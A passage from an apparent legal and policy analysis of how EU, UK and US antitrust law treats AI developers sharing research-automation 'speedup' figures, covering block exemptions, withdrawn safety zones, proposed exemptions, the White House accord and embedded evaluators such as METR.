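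The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* (2023), known as the research and development block exemption, automatically exempts some research agreements. It covers research that companies do through a joint team, through a third party they hire together, or by dividing the work between them. It also covers research that one company pays another to do, and joint use of the results. All the parties must have full access to the final results. If they are competitors, their combined market share must not exceed 25% when they sign, a limit that the leading developers would probably exceed. The parties also lose the exemption if they restrict one another's research in unrelated fields, or in the same field once the project ends.

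A pool that only shares measures probably would not qualify for the exemption, whatever its members' market share. Its members might argue that they had hired a third party to carry out a "systematic study", a phrase from the regulation's definition of research and development. But the agreement must concern research into a product, technology or process, and the pool would develop none. Each developer would continue its own research and share only measures of its progress.

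Developers that jointly built a new test of automated research would have a better claim to the exemption, since the test could count as a technology. They could also exchange the information they needed to build it, but the exemption would not cover quarterly reports of everyone's results after the test was finished. Companies have to assess a pool that falls outside the exemption under the ordinary rules, and it may still be legal.

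### The UK position

The UK's Competition Act 1998 contains a prohibition modeled on Article 101 and an exemption with essentially the same four conditions. UK courts must generally avoid inconsistency with EU rulings made before the end of 2020, though they can depart from them for specific reasons, such as differences between the two markets. Those rulings include T-Mobile, after which Alan Davis, a competition lawyer at Pinsent Masons, told Out-Law that companies could get into trouble for exchanging information even if they never met. *Banco BPN* came later, so it does not bind UK courts, but they may take it into account.

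The UK has had its own research block exemption since January 2023. Like the EU's, it has a 25% limit, but it is stricter about companies competing to invent something new, which qualify only if at least three comparable research efforts exist outside their agreement. In the EU, the Commission can instead withdraw the exemption from an individual agreement that substantially reduces competition in research. The difference could matter to frontier developers that want to build something together, because few companies do comparable work.

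The UK's Competition and Markets Authority is more flexible than the European Commission about climate change agreements. Its 2023 guidance lets companies justify an agreement to fight climate change by counting the benefits to all UK consumers, not just their own customers. AI developers could ask for similar treatment for agreements that reduce catastrophic risks from AI, but the climate guidance does not cover those agreements.

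UK customers can also bring large group claims. Hua and Belfield mention a case against Mastercard that sought £14 billion on behalf of 46 million consumers. The case later settled for £200 million, which suggests that the amount claimed is a poor guide to the likely cost. But it shows that UK customers could also bring a lawsuit like the one US subscribers filed against AI developers in September.

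### An early analysis of AI cooperation

Hua and Belfield examined 14 ways in which AI companies might cooperate on safety, including information exchanges, mutual monitoring and common standards. They also considered OpenAI's "assist clause", a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to building highly capable AI, and to help it instead. They concluded that these arrangements should not raise serious competition concerns if companies structure them carefully, but warned that legal uncertainty could deter companies from cooperating even without an investigation.

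Hua and Belfield's conclusion is more persuasive for standards and reports of safety incidents than for speedup figures, which reveal more about how companies compete. They also wrote before the 2023 guidelines and *Banco BPN*, and before AI models became such large commercial products. In the 2023 guidelines, the Commission added a chapter on sustainability agreements but not one on AI safety. It also stated that companies remain responsible for an unlawful agreement even if a public authority encouraged it. A minister's support for sharing speedup figures would therefore not protect companies that shared them.

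### Would the three invented figures change category?

The three examples from the US section keep the same order of risk in Europe, but the legal test may change.

| Information exchanged privately | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year-old industry average | Rule of reason, low risk | Proof of effects needed, low risk |
| Last quarter's automation rate for each named developer | Rule of reason, fairly high risk | Probably proof of effects, but possibly a restriction by object |
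| Planned date and compute budget for an automated researcher | Rule of reason, highest risk | Probably a restriction by object |

Plans are the information most likely to move from a category that requires proof of harm to one that does not. In the EU, a plan's date and budget would be confidential and would directly reveal how a developer intended to compete. The European Commission lists exchanges of future capacity and commercial strategy among those that authorities and courts have treated as restrictions by object, which require no proof of harm. Sharing such plans at a single meeting could be enough for an infringement.

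The quarterly rates are harder to classify because they describe past work. An authority would have a stronger case for a restriction by object if developers exchanged them alongside their release schedules or met afterward to discuss how each would respond. UK courts would probably reach similar results, though they would be freer to reject the approach in *Banco BPN* and require proof that the exchange had harmed competition.

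## What legal protection exists, and should AI developers get more?

The EU's research exemption sets a market share limit that companies can check for themselves. US agencies used to publish similar limits, known as safety zones or safe harbors, and normally did not challenge arrangements that stayed within them. These zones did not bind courts or private plaintiffs, but companies could plan around them. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have withdrawn the ones that mattered most for sharing information. In 2026 enforcers, AI companies and antitrust lawyers argued about what should replace them.

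### The safety zones that the agencies withdrew

The safety zone that would have best suited a pooled report was in Statement 6 of the agencies' 1996 health care policy, which set out when they would normally not challenge a survey of hospital prices or wages. According to the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a market-oriented research group, an independent third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. At least five contributors had to take part, none could supply more than 25% of the data, and the third party could report the results only in aggregated form.

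A survey that did not meet one of these conditions was not automatically illegal. Companies outside health care also followed the rules, although the zone did not formally cover them. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) wrote that many lawyers in a wide range of industries had relied on Statement 6 for nearly three decades.

Suppose five developers had sent their automation rates to a university every quarter, and the university had published a plain average more than three months later. They would have met all the conditions except being in health care, and their lawyers could have cited the statement as a sign of what the agencies tolerated. (Whether five contributors are enough to hide each one's figure is a separate, mathematical question.)

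In 2000 the agencies added general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. These contained a safety zone for collaborations whose members together held at most 20% of each affected market. It did not cover agreements that were per se illegal, those the agencies would challenge without a detailed market analysis, or those that amounted to a merger. Another safety zone, for competition in research, applied if at least three independent research efforts outside the collaboration could closely compete with it.

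Neither would have helped the leading AI developers much. Their combined share probably exceeds 20%, and if all of them joined a pool, fewer than three comparable efforts might remain outside it. The guidelines' general advice was more useful. For example, the agencies explained that exchanging old or aggregated data is usually less worrying than exchanging current plans or one company's figures.

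The Justice Department withdrew the health care statements, which it considered too permissive about information sharing, in February 2023, and the FTC did the same that July. Doha Mekki, a senior department official, argued that machine learning and pricing algorithms could make even data more than three months old valuable to competitors. This objection applies less to speedup figures than to prices, because an average automation rate gives an algorithm far less data to analyze than thousands of hospital bills do.

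In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew the 2000 guidelines, arguing that they were out of date and risked creating safe harbors with no basis in the antitrust statutes. ICLE replies that a safety zone needs no such basis, because the agency is only telling companies how it plans to use its limited resources. That is a fair answer to the legal objection, but it does not show that the old thresholds were set at the right level. FTC commissioners Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson dissented from the withdrawal. Holyoak warned that businesses would be left "grasping in the dark", and Ferguson now chairs the commission.

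On February 23, 2026, the two agencies began a public inquiry into new guidance (Justice Department, 2026). They asked which new technologies and business models needed attention, and gave algorithmic pricing, data sharing and labor collaborations as examples. The FTC quoted Ferguson as saying the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark". Comments were due by April 24.

The agencies were still working on the guidelines in July, when the Chamber of Commerce asked its panel of antitrust experts what the guidelines should contain. Several wanted safety zones back, and one wanted the agencies to revive and update Statement 6. Another thought the guidelines didn't need exact numbers of competitors or ages of data, as long as they gave companies some standards to apply. No replacement seems to have appeared by early December.

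### The protections that remain

Miller argues that several existing legal mechanisms offer AI companies different degrees of protection and oversight. The main ones are a research statute, a cybersecurity exemption, government-sponsored agreements, and letters in which an agency says whether it would sue. All of them predate frontier AI.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research, and it comes closer to covering speedup figures than the EU's research exemption does. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) points out that the Act's definition of a joint venture includes collecting and exchanging research information. Developers could argue that pooling automation rates fits this definition, even if they build nothing together.

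The law guarantees that courts will judge a venture under the rule of reason, as they already do for most information exchanges, but it does not make the venture immune. Its limit on damages is more valuable. If the members notify both agencies within 90 days of signing a written agreement, successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of three times as much. A pool found to have cost customers $100 million would owe them $100 million plus legal costs, not $300 million. The members may also recover their own legal fees if a plaintiff brings a frivolous case.

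The law does not protect exchanges of information about costs, prices or sales unless the venture reasonably needs them. It might therefore protect a pool of task success rates, but not one that also collected each researcher's daily spending on AI. It also excludes most agreements that restrict members' other research and, as Felstead notes, agreements to restrict output, so it would give little protection to a pool that helped police a pacing agreement.

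Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that the notification process rarely suits AI safety work, because researchers who discover a danger need to talk to one another quickly and may have no formal contract. This is less of a problem for a quarterly pool, whose members would need written terms anyway and could file the notice before sharing any figures. But the government would publish the members' names and the purpose of the venture.

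A 2004 amendment gives similar protection to organizations that develop technical standards through an open and balanced process. Such an organization would face less risk of triple damages if it defined what counts as an automated research task. The protection covers the organization but not the companies that take part.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts private companies from antitrust liability for sharing information about cyber threats or defenses for a cybersecurity purpose, such as the signature of a new piece of malware or a way to block it. The exemption also defeats private antitrust lawsuits. But it does not cover figures such as the share of research tasks that agents complete, because they are not information about cyber threats or defenses. The act also expressly does not permit exchanges of cost information or plans for future competition.

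The act's legal status also needs checking. It expired on September 30, 2025, and six weeks later Congress revived it until the end of January 2026. Since then it has depended on further extensions. Separately, the agencies declared in 2014 that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing genuine cybersecurity information. They left that statement in place when they withdrew the 2000 guidelines, but it does not bind private plaintiffs and, like the act, it covers only cybersecurity information.

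Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government bring competitors together to make voluntary agreements when it finds a threat to national defense. The attorney general must first conclude that the government could not reasonably achieve its purpose with less harm to competition. Officials supervise the meetings, and companies that follow the rules gain a defense against federal and state antitrust claims for what they do under the agreement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

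Unlike the cybersecurity exemption, Section 708 is not limited to one type of information. The government could use it for exchanging speedup figures, or perhaps for a coordinated slowdown, if officials concluded that uncontrolled AI research threatened national defense. But developers cannot invoke it on their own. Just Security notes that the Trump administration pledged in April 2026 to help companies coordinate against foreign attempts to copy their models. However, the administration has been hostile to an exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

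Companies can describe a planned arrangement to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would sue. The department answers in a business review letter, which states only its current intentions. The FTC offers advisory opinions, some from the commissioners and some only from staff. If the commissioners withdraw an opinion they issued, the FTC will not act against a company for having relied on it in good faith, provided that the company described its plan accurately and stops promptly after the withdrawal.

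Neither document stops a state or a private plaintiff from suing. Both can take months to get, which is too slow for urgent collaboration, according to Just Security. A pooled report is not urgent. Its organizer would know in advance who would contribute, how old the data would be and who would see it, which are the details an agency needs to judge an exchange. The main drawback is that the developers would have to ask before they started sharing.

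Past letters suggest what might persuade the department. In 2000 it cleared a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute, an energy research group, to exchange cybersecurity information, after the institute promised that members would not share sensitive data such as prices. In 2020 it cleared Avanci's plan to license many companies' 5G patents as a bundle. ICLE notes that the department considered it a key safeguard that each patent owner could still license its own patents separately. A pool of speedup figures could offer a comparable safeguard by letting each developer publish its own figure at any time.

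A letter would therefore probably be the most practical protection for a pool today. It would make a federal lawsuit unlikely, and the developers could also file a notice under the research act to cap the damages in a private lawsuit, though neither would help in Europe.

### What AI companies and their supporters want

AI companies have gone from asking for a clearer explanation of antitrust law to asking for changes in what it allows. In June 2023, Anthropic asked regulators for "guidance on permissible AI industry safety coordination", in comments quoted by the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for antitrust permission so that rivals could coordinate a slower pace of development. By October, AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow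 down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

The main argument for both is that companies avoid useful and probably lawful safety work because they cannot predict how a court or agency will treat it. Felstead thinks this may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only publicly released models when they evaluated each other's systems in 2025. Just Security describes a more direct example. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, testified that its members had discussed how to identify distillation (training a model on the outputs of a rival's model) by foreign companies, but that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it.

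Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC now at the market-oriented Mercatus Center, adds an economic argument in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*. Companies bear the legal risk of a collaboration but receive only part of its benefit to society, so they will abandon some projects that would have been worthwhile for everyone. These losses are easy to overlook because the research or safety tests never take place.

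Much of this evidence comes from people who want the law to change, and a company that dislikes sharing with rivals may use antitrust as an excuse. Just Security itself accepts that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also hold companies back. OpenAI decided in September to talk to its rivals without waiting for an exemption, so antitrust risk does not always stop companies from talking. The law probably deters some cooperation, but nobody has measured how much.

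Supporters disagree about how large a change is needed. Abbott wants the agencies to publish safety zones for joint research, shared data centers and power supplies, technical standards, and some exchanges of information. The zones would not cover agreements on price, output or wages, or exchanges of sensitive information that the project did not need. The Competitive Enterprise Institute wants a safety zone limited to AI safety and security. It argues that the 2014 cybersecurity statement focuses on details such as threat signatures and internet addresses, and does not adequately cover newer problems such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safeguards.

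ICLE's proposal is the most detailed. It would bring back the 20% zone, create a 25% zone for joint research, and give members two more years of protection if their success took them over the limit. ICLE points out that in the EU, two companies with a combined market share of 22% can quickly establish that a joint research project is lawful, while in the US they have to pay for a full legal analysis. To support the research zone, ICLE cites the model by Kamien, Muller and Zang, though that model is evidence for only certain kinds of cooperation. The leading AI developers would probably exceed both limits anyway.

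Just Security argues that guidance cannot be enough because it leaves private plaintiffs and states free to sue. Federal guidance could not have prevented Buist, the subscribers' lawsuit over an alleged slowdown, for example. There is also a precedent in cybersecurity, where companies remained uncertain after the agencies' 2014 statement and Congress passed the exemption 20 months later. Just Security concedes that the exemption may not have changed much about what was legal, but says it made the law far clearer.

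Felstead suggests that Congress could amend the research act to allow restrictions on output that reduce a specific risk, such as a pause after a model shows a dangerous new ability. The restrictions would require a transparent process, a time limit and a review. Alternatively, Congress could create an exemption for sharing information about the risks of frontier models, similar to the one for cyber threats.

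A bill now before Congress combines elements of both. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on July 23 with two members of the House. It would protect companies that share information, help one another or coordinate delays in order to address six kinds of risk:

- theft, distillation or weaponization of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security
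- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- certain serious risks to critical infrastructure
- a large reduction in people's ability to oversee AI or turn it off
- AI improving itself in a way that poses one of these dangers
- weak protection against unauthorized access, if it poses one of these dangers or one of the four countries directs the access

The companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to address such a risk. They would also need internal controls on how they used what they received, and would have to notify the Justice Department before coordinating a delay. The department could still ask a court to stop conduct that was reasonably likely to make the risks worse. Just Security concludes that these safeguards make abuse highly unlikely, though its contributors developed a similar proposal a year earlier and support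 the bill. But the safeguards may be too strict to reassure a cautious lawyer. Companies rarely make decisions for only one reason, and a developer that learned something commercially useful from an exchange would have trouble proving that it hadn't joined partly for that purpose.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had earlier in the year secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill. The idea therefore had some support in Congress before the industry's leaders began calling for a slowdown in September.

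### The case against an exemption

Ferguson responded to those calls within days, saying "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

Combining an exemption with regulation could suit the largest companies. The exemption would let them stop racing one another, and the regulation could prevent a smaller company from overtaking them while they held back. The Trump administration expressed a similar suspicion when it called the October request "moat-digging", a moat being anything that protects a company from competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" and proposes its own structure for safety talks until Washington has better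 leadership.

But companies that ask for both may be acting in good faith. A company that sincerely believed the race was dangerous would want rules that bind everyone, and might want permission to coordinate until those rules arrived. A law can also be good even if the companies that asked for it were self-interested. Suspicion of bad faith is a stronger argument against a broad exemption that companies could interpret for themselves than against a narrow one that required them to prove their purpose and report to the government. It also isn't an argument against guidance, which Ferguson himself wants. Another top US official took a more open position in September, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

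Most antitrust specialists also seem to oppose an exemption, judging by a November survey. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its expert panel whether companies that agree to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities for safety reasons should get special protection. The most common answer was that they need guidance but no exemption. The panel is small and a business lobby chose its members, so their reasons are more informative than the size of the majority.

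Some thought even guidance was unnecessary. One argued that the real problem was safety, and that the government should regulate developers in advance because they had already shown that their own incentives would not make AI safe. Another admitted that leaving the law unchanged might discourage some useful cooperation, but did not think this justified an exception, and suggested that a standards organization could deal with safety under existing law.

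Those in the middle generally trusted the rule of reason but wanted faster answers from the agencies. One noted that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that harm competition. Another warned that Congress was unlikely to write a coherent exemption, but also had doubts about how well today's agencies would perform. If the agencies can't be trusted to judge safety agreements, they may not write good guidance about them either, which makes it awkward to rely on them for faster answers.

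One expert disputed that existing law can accommodate a slowdown for safety. Agencies and courts would have to weigh the loss of competition against the gain in safety, and the Supreme Court arguably ruled that out in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. If they did this for AI, other industries could ask them to weigh other social goals. This expert preferred agency guidance to a statute because guidance is easier to change as technology develops. At least one panelist was willing to consider an exemption, fearing a "slippery slope" if companies coordinated explicitly without a clear rule.

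The ruling on the engineers is a problem for the middle position, however. An agency can promise not to sue over a slowdown, but only Congress can make courts accept safety as a defense when a customer sues. Guidance may therefore be enough for a safety test or a pooled statistic, which companies can defend as good for competition, but it would give weak protection to an agreement to compete less.

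### Which proposals would cover speedup figures?

The dispute is mostly about threats, safety tests or a slowdown, and rarely about measures of research speed. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists the kinds of information developers could usefully share, including safety incidents, alignment methods and evaluation metrics. A common definition of research automation might count as an evaluation metric, but the list does not include each company's results.

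| Proposal | What it would protect | Would it cover speedup figures? |
|---|---|---|
| ICLE's safety zone for data | Aggregated or anonymized data that a third party manages | Probably, for a pooled average of past results |
| Statement 6, revived and updated | Surveys of prices and costs | Perhaps, if the agencies extended it beyond prices and costs |
| The Schiff–Banks bill | Sharing, assistance and delays that address six listed risks | Possibly, if reducing a listed risk was the only purpose |
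| Felstead's exemption for AI risks | Sharing information about the risks of frontier models | Depends on how Congress defined a risk |
| Felstead's change to the research act | Pauses and other limits linked to a specific risk | Adds little, since the act already covers some research information |
| Abbott's safety zones | Joint research, infrastructure, standards, and benchmarks of privacy, security and portability tools | Common definitions yes, companies' results probably not |
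| Competitive Enterprise Institute's safety zone | Work on AI safety and security | Unclear, since it does not mention research speed |
| The broad exemption that AI companies want | A coordinated slowdown | Perhaps, as a way to check that everyone had slowed down |

ICLE's zone for data would fit a pooled report best, and unlike its zones for collaborations, it has no market share limit. An independent third party would have to run the pool, and companies in the market would need access on equal terms, which publishing the report would easily provide. The zone would exclude business plans and current data on prices, output and capacity, so it would not cover a developer's reserved computing power or its target date for an automated researcher. It would probably cover an average of last quarter's task success rates. ICLE's four conditions don't set a minimum age for the data or a minimum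 number of contributors, but ICLE also wants the agencies to use the 1996 rules as a baseline, so a pool might still need five contributors and a three-month delay.

The Schiff–Banks bill mentions autonomous improvement, which is very close to what a speedup figure measures, but covers it only if the improvement poses one of the other listed dangers. A developer could plausibly argue that regular figures would warn of AI progressing too fast for people to oversee. Its argument would be much weaker if it also wanted to find out whether it was ahead or whether its rivals' coding agents were better. The internal controls the bill requires would also be hard to apply, for the same reason a clean team would be.

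Under current law, developers that use speedup figures to monitor a pacing agreement strengthen the case against themselves. Under the bill, the same monitoring could count as protected information sharing if the developers had notified the Justice Department of a delay that addressed a listed risk. Sharing figures for reasons unrelated to a slowdown might then have weaker protection than sharing them to enforce one. The department could also ask a court to stop the exchange if it made developers race harder, as the model in *Racing to the Precipice* suggests it could, even if the developers had meant well.

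## Does reporting to a government or an outside evaluator avoid the problem?

A developer that reports its figures only to a government agency or an outside evaluator has made no agreement with a rival, so neither Section 1 of the Sherman Act nor Article 101 of the EU treaty normally applies. The developer would not need an exemption to share its figures this way.

The antitrust risk returns if the information reaches other developers. An official might tell one company that a rival has automated 60% of its research, hoping the company will then take safety more seriously. A rival might request the report under a freedom of information law, or the agency might invite all the developers to discuss their reports. A developer whose figure leaks in one of these ways has probably broken no law. Its legal position would be much weaker if the developers had reported because they expected the agency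 to pass their figures to one another.

Information can also harm competition when nobody has broken the law. Danish concrete prices rose after the competition authority published what each firm charged. A government that published each developer's research plans could do similar damage, even though the developers would have made no agreement for customers to challenge.

### Lobbying, regulation and official encouragement

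Companies may lobby the government together. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that railroads did not violate the Sherman Act by campaigning jointly for laws that would hurt truckers. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) confirmed that this protection extends to joint lobbying of executive officials. Under the Noerr–Pennington doctrine, developers can jointly ask Congress to require speedup reports or to limit the pace of research, whatever their motive. The main exception is for shams, such as a baseless petition that a company files only to delay a competitor.

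The doctrine does not protect everything companies do while they wait for the government to act. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held that they could lobby for higher fees but not boycott the city to get them. Developers that jointly stopped training models until Congress passed a safety law would face the same objection.

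The doctrine also generally does not cover attempts to influence a private body. In *Allied Tube*, the Court rejected the steel conduit makers' argument that packing the standards meeting was a form of petitioning because many governments adopted the resulting code into law. Developers therefore could not treat talks at an industry forum as lobbying just because officials might later adopt its standards.

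Regulation can displace antitrust law, but courts are reluctant to infer this when Congress has not said so. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), investors accused investment banks of colluding over the sale of newly listed shares. The Supreme Court blocked the lawsuit because the Securities and Exchange Commission had authority over the banks' conduct and actively used it, and because antitrust courts might forbid what the regulator allowed.

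*National Gerimedical Hospital v. Blue Cross* (1981) is closer to the position of AI developers. An insurer refused to contract with a new hospital because the hospital lacked approval from a local planning agency set up under federal law. The insurer said it was helping carry out the government's plan. The Supreme Court denied the insurer antitrust immunity because no regulator had ordered it to turn the hospital away.

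A statute requiring developers to report their automation rates would carry much less antitrust risk. Felstead argues that companies obeying a mandatory pause would plainly not be conspiring, and the same reasoning applies to mandatory reporting. But the statute would not protect developers that met privately to compare what they had filed.

Informal approval from officials gives much less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had bought surplus gasoline to support its price argued that federal officials knew of the program and approved of it. The Supreme Court held that such approval would not have made the program lawful, because Congress had set a procedure for obtaining immunity and the companies had not followed it. The Trump administration also seems to accept that immunity is a matter for Congress. The White House's *National Policy Framework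 for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Congress to consider letting copyright holders negotiate collectively with AI companies without antitrust liability.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, it calls for four layers of control:

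- internal monitoring of models during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements.

The accord would probably give the companies no immunity, because Congress did not authorize it and no agency has the job of supervising what companies do under it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as formalizing industry self-regulation, which is nearly the opposite of the active supervision that protected the banks in *Credit Suisse*.

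Most of the commitments don't need immunity, because a developer can hire an auditor or create a board committee without learning anything about its rivals' research. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the signatories also declared each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. That declaration would help them argue that they did not promise one another a common pace.

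The regular meetings are riskier. Engineers could probably compare general methods for catching agents that misbehave. But if they said how much research their agents do, or when they expected to automate the rest, they would be exchanging sensitive information without antitrust protection from Congress, even though the president had encouraged the meetings.

The president's signature would still help the developers in practice. His Justice Department is unlikely to sue over meetings he endorsed, and his approval would make it harder to prove the intent that a criminal conviction requires. But it would not stop a state attorney general or paying subscribers from suing, and a later administration might take a different view.

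The government's review of new models raises a similar problem. In June Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government early access to their models for a voluntary 30-day review (Semafor, *Trump signs AI order after delay*, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this process amounts to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. If so, developers are under real pressure to comply, but there is no licensing statute from which a court could infer antitrust immunity. Developers don't need immunity when each gives the government its own model, but they might if officials used the reviews to coordinate release dates.

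The administration also has not published the framework for the reviews, so outsiders cannot judge whether the government asks about research automation or who sees the answers. In a September letter to Trump, a coalition of advocates including ARI (2026), an AI policy group, asked the administration to publish it.

### What developers already have to report

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes close to requiring reports on research automation. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that includes how they handle catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

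Automated research is an internal use, so the summaries could discuss it. But the law does not require a speedup figure, and a developer could describe its risk assessment without saying what share of tasks its agents complete. The public can read the framework, minus any trade secrets the developer removes, but cannot obtain the internal-use summaries under the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about serious safety incidents. This is a small precedent for a pooled report, although it does not cover research speed.

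The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary 2025 code of practice explains how to comply and lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities to consider when identifying them. Companies that follow its safety chapter send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of these models before selling it in the EU. They publish a summary only if assessing or reducing systemic risks requires it, and may leave out sensitive commercial information.

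The EU rules cover what a model can do and what risks it poses but, like California's, not how much faster a company's research has become. They may also not cover some internal use at all, because the AI Act exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market. Officials must protect trade secrets in the information they receive.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require safety frameworks and system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic wants US federal law to require public reports on a developer's overall risks as well, at least every six months according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A government could hardly enforce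 a speed limit without measuring research automation, so such a law might make developers report a speedup figure. They would then be reporting it because the law required it, without needing an agreement with one another.

### One evaluator inside several developers

An outside evaluator can also link competitors in what lawyers call a hub-and-spoke agreement. The intermediary is the hub, and its arrangements with each competitor are the spokes. US courts usually also require a "rim", meaning an agreement among the competitors themselves. In *Interstate Circuit*, the theater manager was the hub, and the Supreme Court inferred the rim from how the film distributors acted on his letter.

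*Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000) shows how an intermediary can organize an agreement among competitors. The retailer wanted toy makers to stop selling popular products to discount warehouse clubs such as Costco. The manufacturers did not want to give up those sales while their rivals kept them, so Toys "R" Us assured each one that the others would go along. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the retailer had organized an agreement among the manufacturers.

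Sharing an intermediary does not by itself prove that rivals agreed with each other. In 2015 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Guitar Center, a large retailer, had organized an agreement among guitar makers to set minimum advertised prices. Each manufacturer had its own reason to accept the retailer's demands, because it did not want to lose a major customer. That ruling binds the California court hearing the Buist case.

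UK courts look more directly at how information flows. In a 2006 case that also involved toys, the Court of Appeal considered a retailer that tells a supplier its future prices, apparently intending the supplier to use them to influence other retailers. The court said that if the supplier passes the prices to a competing retailer that understands where they came from and uses them to set its own prices, all three have taken part in an unlawful practice. An intermediary can be liable even if it sells nothing in the market. In 2015 the European Court of Justice upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a consultancy that had organized meetings for a cartel of chemical companies.

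METR could become a hub because it works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Six of its employees have workspace and equipment at Anthropic, and access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require redactions in predefined categories, and decides which information belongs in those categories. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). These evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

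These contracts look like separate agreements rather than a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, since each company can have its own reasons to invite evaluators in, such as reassuring customers. A plaintiff would need evidence that the developers agreed to use the same evaluator to watch one another, or that METR passed messages between them. Amodei's remark about verifying pacing commitments would not be enough.

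Redactions lower the risk that a published report will inform competitors. The terms of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) let METR disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evidence METR could not describe included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Forecasts are especially sensitive because they can reveal a company's plans.

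The public can still learn something from a heavily redacted assessment. According to Brinsa, METR used Anthropic's private risk report to calculate that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. That figure is more precise than anything in Anthropic's public statement.

Even if reports are redacted, evaluators can reveal one developer's information to another in conversation. If an evaluator who has worked at Anthropic asks OpenAI's researchers why they haven't automated a certain kind of experiment, the question could reveal that Anthropic has. A comparison that doesn't name the other developer can also identify it. If an evaluator is known to work inside only two developers, telling one that it is "ahead of the other company we studied" reveals that the other is behind.

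Personal ties between evaluators and AI companies make leaks harder to control. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent enough, citing METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. Bot Mutiny also notes that one member of the assessment team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. None of this shows that anyone leaked information, but an evaluator who later joined one developer could bring knowledge of another. Hackers could also steal such information. METR reported two security incidents earlier in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

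An evaluator that serves rivals could assign a separate team to each and keep the teams' files separate. It could also bar staff from moving directly from one developer's team to another's, and publish any comparison to everyone at once. Anthropic's proposed federal rules include a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to prevent companies from choosing a lenient one. If a public body assigned evaluators, it would also be harder to claim that developers had chosen a shared evaluator to exchange information.

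### A statistical agency for AI research

A statistical agency could collect speedup figures without asking developers to agree on anything. The US government already does this for other research data. The Census Bureau requires companies to report their research spending and staff numbers, and the National Science Foundation publishes the totals. For speedup figures, an agency would define a research task and decide what counts as completing it unaided. Each developer would report every quarter how many tasks its agents attempted and completed, and the agency would publish one completion rate for the whole group.

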